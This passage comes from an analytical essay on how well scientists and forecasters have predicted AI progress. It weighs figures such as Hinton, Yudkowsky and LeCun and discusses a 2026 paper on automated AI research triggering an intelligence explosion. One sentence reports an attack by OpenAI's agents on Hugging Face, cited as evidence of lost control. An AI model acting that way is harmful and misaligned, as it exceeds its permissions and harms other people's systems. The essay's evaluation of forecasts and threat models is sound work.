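Forecasts about driverless cars have also been too early. In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the American ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that private car ownership would "all-but end" in major American cities by 2025.

Both dates have passed. At the end of 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, was providing about 450,000 paid rides a week. That was less than 3 per cent of Lyft's weekly total of well over 15 million, nearly all with human drivers. In most major American cities, most households still own a car.

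Zimmer's forecast is weaker evidence about scientists than Hinton's because he was an executive with a service to sell. The delay came first from the technology, which he overestimated. In 2021 the cars still could not drive safely without a person in most places. By 2025 driverless taxis were working well in several cities, and further growth depended more on building vehicles, getting permission from local authorities and cutting costs.

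### Capability and effects on work

Experts may have underestimated what AI can do on tests and overestimated how much it will change work. The table compares the evidence for each claim.

| Forecast | What it concerned | Compared with events |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 milestones | Capability | No strong bias |
| AI Impacts, 2022 milestones | Capability | Too slow |
| Forecasting Research Institute, four AI results | Capability | Too slow |
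| Metaculus, benchmarks | Capability | Too slow |
| Expert panel, LiveCodeBench Pro | Capability | Probably too slow |
| Hinton, 2016 | Capability and jobs | Too fast |
| Zimmer, 2016 | Capability and adoption | Too fast |
| Metaculus, economic indicators | Economic effects | Slightly too fast, perhaps by chance |
| Cotra and Wildeford, AI companies' revenue in 2025 | Adoption | Too low |

The first half has good support for forecasts made between 2019 and 2025. Different organisers questioned different people and found errors in the same direction. These four failures are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because the same rapid improvement in language models surprised everyone. The evidence also concerns tasks that a computer can do with text, code or images. Folding laundry, a physical task, was among the overdue milestones when Alexander graded the 2016 survey in 2023.

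There is little evidence on how well experts have forecast AI's effects on work. Hinton's and Zimmer's predictions are famous partly because they were wrong, so they can't show what a typical expert expected. The Metaculus forecasts were systematic and their error was small, but they concerned company values and similar measures. Nobody has yet scored a large set of experts' forecasts about employment.

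The last row of the table contradicts the second half. Matthews reports in *The AI people have been right a lot* that the forecasts for 2025 by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford were very accurate, and that their main mistake was to greatly underestimate AI companies' revenue. Matthews, who works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, chose these two because he already trusted their judgment, so they are not a random sample, and neither are Hinton and Zimmer. Revenue can also rise quickly while the number of jobs hardly changes.

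*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains forecasts that will allow more informative tests. According to Portfolio, its experts expect generative AI, which produces text and images, to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, while the median member of the public expects 10 per cent. If the true figure is nearer 10, it will be the first large, systematic sign that experts overestimate how fast AI spreads through workplaces, though it won't show what happened to jobs.

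## How much should a scientist's authority count on AI questions?

In September 2026 Hinton told members of Congress that they had about a year to act on AI. Anyone who hears such a statement has to decide how much weight to give it before seeing whether it is right. The surveys and tournaments since 2016 had scored experts as groups, so they gave no measure of Hinton's own accuracy.

Many people decide how much weight to give a scientist's view of AI by analogy with past predictions. Some cite Wilbur Wright, Rutherford and Fermi as evidence that a scientist's doubts don't guarantee a technology is far off, while others conclude from Simon and Minsky that a scientist's excitement is no sign that one is near.

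### When scientists doubt

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky cites how wrong Wilbur Wright and Fermi were. He also argues that the date of an invention depends on the people who know most, while the typical expert judges by what he can't do himself and by this year's tools. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier. So a researcher who finds his work laborious learns little from that about how laborious it will be in ten years.

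Yudkowsky once asked a conference panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that artificial general intelligence was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered, naming a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them and a score of 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60 per cent. Yudkowsky concluded from the silence that the panel's confidence was not based on a model of progress.

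The two answers were better than he feared. Programs soon reached about 70 per cent on the schemas, but they did not reach 90 until 2019, after the two years were up, and no robot could yet reliably unload a dishwasher in an ordinary kitchen. So when pressed, these experts could correctly say what AI would not do within two years, but that doesn't show that they had grounds for saying "very far off".

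The philosopher Toby Ord draws a more limited conclusion in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage quoted by Aird (2020) in *Failures in technology forecasting?*. Ord accepts that an eminent scientist's confident denial is a reason to be sceptical of a technology, but not "to bet our lives against it". His argument holds even if such scientists are usually right, as long as they are wrong often enough to matter when the stakes are very high.

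Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard in *Human Compatible* (2019) as a warning against betting that human ingenuity will fail. Another of his arguments for preparing early, as Yudkowsky reports it, doesn't depend on history. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. This argument holds even if the experts who say "thirty years" are exactly right.

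It does assume that early work would be useful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, people could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, lists four problems that people wish they had tackled decades ago: climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance and the housing shortage. The group chose these examples because early action would have helped, so they can't show how often it does. It is more useful to ask whether anyone can name work worth doing now. Yudkowsky cites three technical research programmes published between 2014 and 2017.

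### Are the famous cases good enough?

Aird largely agrees with Ord and Yudkowsky but thinks their examples are less clear-cut than they suggest. Rutherford's speech provoked Szilard into looking for a chain reaction, so it was no coincidence that the idea came soon afterwards. Fermi's "remote possibility" meant ten per cent, which may have been a good estimate. Wilbur Wright may have invented or misremembered his prediction that flight was fifty years away, or made it only out of frustration. Yudkowsky also cites the world's surprise at Hiroshima, but the bomb was a wartime secret, while civilian companies were leading AI research fairly openly when Aird wrote.

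Aird's more serious objection is that Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell share one small set of cases, which they probably found by looking for mistakes. Their sample therefore has the same selection bias as a book of blunders. He adds that if three careful writers all use these murky examples, clear ones may be hard to find.

Some of his readers disagreed. One thought the Rutherford case was more alarming if Rutherford's forecast had led someone to refute it, because nobody could have foreseen that. Another argued that it hardly matters whether Fermi's private figure was reasonable, because researchers who call a ten per cent chance "remote" in public mislead their listeners as badly as if they had misjudged it. That is a fair complaint about how experts talk, but a listener can ask for a number, as Rabi did. The same reader pointed out that less than four years before Fermi produced a chain reaction,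 he still thought one was probably impossible. The forecast was hard because Fermi didn't have the facts that would settle the question, and the reader's point doesn't show that he made it badly.

Yudkowsky and Soares take a harder line on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book. They write that some people defend Fermi by suggesting sensible reasons for his doubt. They reply that, because a chain reaction was possible, such reasons show only that people can always find plausible arguments against something true. This is a useful warning about clever arguments, but it treats Fermi's estimate of ten per cent as a denial. They do say that a possible disaster can be remote enough to ignore.

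Even hand-picked cases can establish a minimum. If flight and nuclear energy are both among the hundred most important technologies in history, and each surprised people who were working on it, then at least two per cent of those hundred technologies surprised people who were working on them. That figure is low, but Ord's argument about high stakes does not need a much higher one.

### When scientists are excited

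Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. In a public conversation with Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, in March 2025, LeCun said that every ten years or so since the 1950s, researchers had discovered a new method and announced that it would produce human-level intelligence within a decade. He said they had been wrong every time, and he thought that people who expected it from language models were wrong too.

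The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a stronger version of the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), because she also explains the pattern of failed predictions. Researchers tend to treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, and to assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for machines. Both mistakes fit what the founders of AI believed about chess. If someone making a bold claim today is making the same mistakes, listeners have a reason to discount the claim apart from the record of past failures.

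The count alone is weak evidence. It relies heavily on predictions that a few famous people made before 1971, and since 2019 experts have underestimated AI's performance on tests more often than they have overestimated it.

People usually conclude too much from failed predictions. If researchers announce every decade that human-level AI is near, whatever the evidence, their latest announcement is no evidence either way. A listener should rely on other evidence rather than conclude that human-level AI must be far away. The same applies to the doubters Yudkowsky cites. If their doubts are no guide to the date, they are no reason to think that success is near.

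### What "fifty years" can mean

Wilbur Wright's estimate was forty-eight years too long, but a sound method can produce an error that large.

Suppose an invention depends on a lucky idea, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody has it. The average wait is 1/0.02, or fifty years. If a year passes without success, the chance is still 2 per cent, so the average remaining wait is still fifty years. A forecaster who knows this will say "fifty years on average" every year, including the year before the invention arrives.

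The chance of success within *n* years is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

| Years from now | Chance that the invention has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 50 | 64% |

About one in twenty-five such forecasts will therefore be followed by success within two years. Someone who searched history for cases like Wilbur Wright's would find some even if every forecaster had been as accurate as possible, so Wright's surprise doesn't necessarily show that he reasoned badly.

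Success within two years is still slight evidence that he underestimated the chance. If the true chance had been 10 per cent a year, success in that time would have been 19 per cent likely instead of 4 per cent, so the event favours the higher figure by nearly five to one. His reasoning also provides direct evidence, since he based his pessimism on one bad season and faulty tables.

The example partly supports Yudkowsky. He says that forecasters feel the same two years before a success as they do fifty years before, and here they do because their situation is the same at both times. He even suggests that the best forecasters may have been those who said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades". But such a forecast is still useful if it includes a probability. A forecaster who correctly puts the chance at 2 per cent a year tells listeners that success in the next two years is unlikely. If the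 correct figure were 10 per cent, success in that time would be much more likely.

Listeners can also make the opposite mistake and take "fifty years" to mean that nothing will happen for decades, though the table shows a nearly one-in-five chance of success within ten years. An expert could prevent this by giving the chance of success by two or three particular dates, as AI Impacts asks its respondents to do.

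A constant yearly chance is probably a poor model of AI, because the number of researchers and the money they spend have grown quickly. If the yearly chance starts at 2 per cent but doubles every three years, the invention is more likely than not to arrive within ten years instead of thirty-five. In that case, someone who says "fifty years" because this year's chance is 2 per cent is mistaken, because he has ignored the growth in effort. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake by ignoring a field's long record of failure, which is some evidence that the yearly chance was lower than people thought.

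### What "impossible" is worth

Listeners can treat a scientist's claim that something is impossible as evidence and work out how much it should change their minds. The figures here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

1. Suppose that scientists say "impossible" of 90 per cent of the proposals that prove infeasible, and of 30 per cent of those that prove feasible.
2. Take 200 proposals, half of them feasible. Before anybody speaks, each has a 50 per cent chance.
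3. Scientists call 90 of the infeasible proposals impossible, and 30 of the feasible ones.
4. Of those 120 proposals, 30 are feasible, which is 25 per cent.

The statement cuts the chance from 50 per cent to 25. The likelihood ratio is 90 to 30, or three to one against the proposal. Its effect on a person's estimate depends on what that estimate was before.

| Chance of feasibility beforehand | After scientists say "impossible" | If they do not say it |
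|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 44% |
| 50% | 25% | 88% |
| 90% | 75% | 98% |

Someone might give human-level AI a high starting probability, near the bottom row of the table, because the human brain is a physical object that already has human-level intelligence. They should then still think it probable after a fairly reliable scientist calls it impossible. Perpetual motion should start with a lower probability than the one in the top row.

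Stories about Kelvin and Newcomb are evidence only about the 30 per cent, the share of feasible things that scientists wrongly reject, and they show only that it is above zero. If that share were 3 per cent, a scientist's verdict of "impossible" would cut a 50 per cent chance that something is feasible to about 3 per cent, and if it were 90 per cent, the verdict would be useless. Measuring the share would require a list of proposals chosen by a rule, such as everything that inventors submitted to one academy in one decade.

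If a second scientist independently reaches the same verdict, the 25 per cent falls to 10. If he is repeating the first scientist or relying on the same flawed argument, it stays at 25. This is one reason a long list of distinguished names can be weaker evidence than it looks.

Even a small remaining chance may justify action. Under the rule that a precaution is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, the 4 per cent in the top row justifies any fully effective precaution that costs less than a twenty-fifth of the loss. Ord can therefore take scientists' doubts seriously while refusing to rely on them being right.

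The same calculation applies to excited claims. Suppose, again only for illustration, that leading researchers predict a breakthrough within five years 80 per cent of the time when one is coming and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't. Their prediction would then raise the chance of a breakthrough from 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. That increase is worth noticing, but the breakthrough would still be unlikely.

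Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the starting figure. They argue that probabilities of an AI catastrophe have no proper foundation, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model. AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war has the same problem. The middle half of forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 between 16 and 40 per cent, and few people would tell governments to ignore that risk. This is a good reason not to treat an uncertain risk as zero, but it doesn't make anybody's number more accurate. When the starting figures are so uncertain, a scientist's reasons matter more than the conclusion, because other people can check the reasons.

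### Hinton's warning to Congress

Hinton spoke behind closed doors at the Capitol. NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), relying on an NBC News report, quotes him as giving lawmakers "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year". He told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI and would get out of control "unless we do something".

Hinton's authority does not cover these claims equally. Whether AI systems help to design their successors is a question about neural networks, the field where he made his reputation, although he has to rely on companies for the current facts. How long Congress has depends on how fast AI improves, how fast a law would take effect and what companies would do in the meantime. He has no special record on the last two. Fortune (2026) reports him describing himself as a theoretical psychologist hiding in computer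 science, which is a joke but also a reasonable account of his expertise.

Hinton's economic predictions are further from his field. He said in September 2025 that AI would create massive unemployment and make most people poorer (Fortune, 2025). His earlier prediction about radiologists was wrong because he assumed that a machine able to do part of a job would soon replace the people who do all of it. A listener should want to know how he has avoided that assumption this time.

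His main argument to Congress was that researchers used to expect superintelligence in thirty or fifty years, and now many of them expect it in only a few. Here he was relying on other researchers' authority, and his claim is true of some researchers more than others. In the latest large survey, AI researchers gave a much later date, though they answered it in 2024. He also called the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face a "little Chernobyl". The attack is real evidence that companies can lose control of their systems, but it does not establish a deadline of a year.

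Hinton's interests give little reason for suspicion. He sold his company to Google, then left Google in 2023, according to Fortune, so he no longer speaks for a firm that builds AI. That makes it more likely that he means what he says, though he could still be wrong.

The briefing was probably the one described in The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, planned for 16 September with Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra as speakers. Semafor reported shortly beforehand that Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. The senators' speakers had therefore been picked by a colleague already committed to restricting AI. All three had warned about AI's dangers before, so their agreement was unsurprising.

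Hinton's warning would be hard to prove wrong. If Congress does nothing and no disaster has happened by the end of 2027, he could say that the chance to prevent one has passed and the consequences are still to come. If Congress acts and no disaster happens, he could say the law worked. He has also estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity after superintelligence arrives, but a single outcome can't show whether that estimate is right. The warning would be easier to test if he named something AI will do by a certain date unless somebody intervenes.

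### The paper on an intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026 Hinton and twenty-one others published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. They argue that AI systems that take over AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. I. J. Good made the same basic argument in 1965, but these researchers can cite measurements. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. A few thousand people now do this work at the leading companies, and computers could run the equivalent of millions more.

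The quantitative argument appears in a Chinese press report, 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. It turns on a number called *r*, the return to research effort. On the usual definition, *r* is how many times AI software doubles in quality when the total effort ever spent on it doubles. Now suppose that AI does all the research:

1. When the software becomes twice as good, the AI workforce does twice as much research in a month.
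2. But the next doubling needs more effort than the last, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
3. Each doubling therefore changes the speed of progress by a factor of 2 ÷ 2^(1/*r*).

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, even with machines doing all the work. The researchers cite historical estimates centred between about 1.2 and 1.9, and calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

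The result is sensitive to *r*, much as Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was to the temperatures he used. In the simple model above, each doubling of software quality speeds progress up by 39 per cent if *r* is 1.9, but by only 12 per cent if it is 1.2. Reaching ten times the original speed takes seven doublings in the first case and twenty in the second. The model also assumes complete automation and ignores any shortage of computers for experiments. In the past, researchers usually had more computing power each year, and their returns may not continue if only the workforce grows.

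The researchers admit much of this. InfoCom's Greek report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) lists three things they say could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion: limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating everything, and diminishing returns to research. Headlines reported the five weeks but left out most of the conditions, as newspapers also did with Rutherford.

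Most of the argument falls within the signatories' expertise, since they include Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The exceptions are how output responds when a workforce grows a thousandfold, which is partly a question for economists, and whether a lead in AI would provoke international conflict, which is a question for political scientists.

The interests here are stronger than Hinton's, and they give reasons both for and against signing. The employees of AI companies signed in a personal capacity, but their employers gain if investors believe that these systems will soon be enormously powerful. The signatories also ask governments for auditors inside the companies and limits on how fast capabilities grow, which would cost those employers money, though large firms might accept such rules partly because smaller rivals would find them harder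 to meet. The most important figures also come from the companies. Twenty-two people who rely on the same internal figures are not twenty-two independent sources, and Hinton's warning to Congress is not separate evidence for his own paper.

Much of the paper concerns what "could" happen, and no outcome can refute those claims, but other parts can be tested. According to a Korean report, 정 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, the researchers think that most AI research projects that now take people months could be automated within two years. Anyone can check that in September 2028. The researchers also want companies to report the share of research that AI does and the pace of progress. If the share rises close to 100 per cent and the pace hardly changes, the feedback loop is weaker than they think.

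### LeCun on language models

The Romanian HotNews.ro report *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* points out that LeCun did not help write the paper. He has argued for years that nobody will reach human-level intelligence by building larger language models. Like Rutherford's claim about accelerators, this is a claim that one method cannot work. LeCun expects machines to reach that level some day by learning how the physical world behaves, largely from video.

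The claim is well within his specialism, and he supports it with arguments that others can check. One compares a child with a language model. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly two million bytes a second through the eyes:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. LeCun concludes that text alone holds too little information about the world. His arithmetic is right, but much of what reaches the eye is repetitive, and a page of text may contain more useful information than a minute of looking at a wall.

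Another of his arguments has fared badly. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of being wrong, and one error spoils the answer, then an answer of *n* pieces has a (1 − *e*)ⁿ chance of being right. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces would be right 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 pieces almost never. Yet by 2026 language models were writing long programs that ran and long proofs that were correct. The formula assumes that a model can't notice and correct an error, but models learned to do so.

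LeCun has also made one prediction specific enough to test. In a January 2022 interview, he said that no model trained on text, however powerful, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. Their answer shows that he underestimated what a model can learn from text, though it doesn't show that they understood physics in general.

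He has a financial interest in being right, since he left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build the kind of system he recommends. But he held the same opinion for years at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models, so the company is more likely a result of his opinion than its cause.

LeCun's claim may be hard to refute because "language model" no longer has a clear meaning. The leading systems of 2026 also learn from images and by trial and error, and they use other programs as tools. If one reached human level, he could say that it was no longer a pure language model. Similarly, Dreyfus's claim about digital computers still holds if it covers only programs with explicit rules. A fair test would have to specify in advance how much training on things other than language is allowed.

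LeCun often points out that a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours, while companies have trained cars for years. AI Futures Project draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that since people can learn from so little experience, it is physically possible, and machines may improve until they can do it too. Both sides accept that today's machines need far more practice than people. They disagree about whether present methods will close the gap, and readers can't settle that by comparing the two sides' eminence.

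Even if LeCun is also right about language models, an intelligence explosion might not be any less likely. To start one, AI systems would need to be good at AI research, which is done mostly on computers and gives quick results. They would not need to drive or clear a table. If they became good enough at research, they might find the method that LeCun thinks is missing. To rule that out, he would have to show that language models can't do original research, and his arguments about children and video don't bear directly on that.
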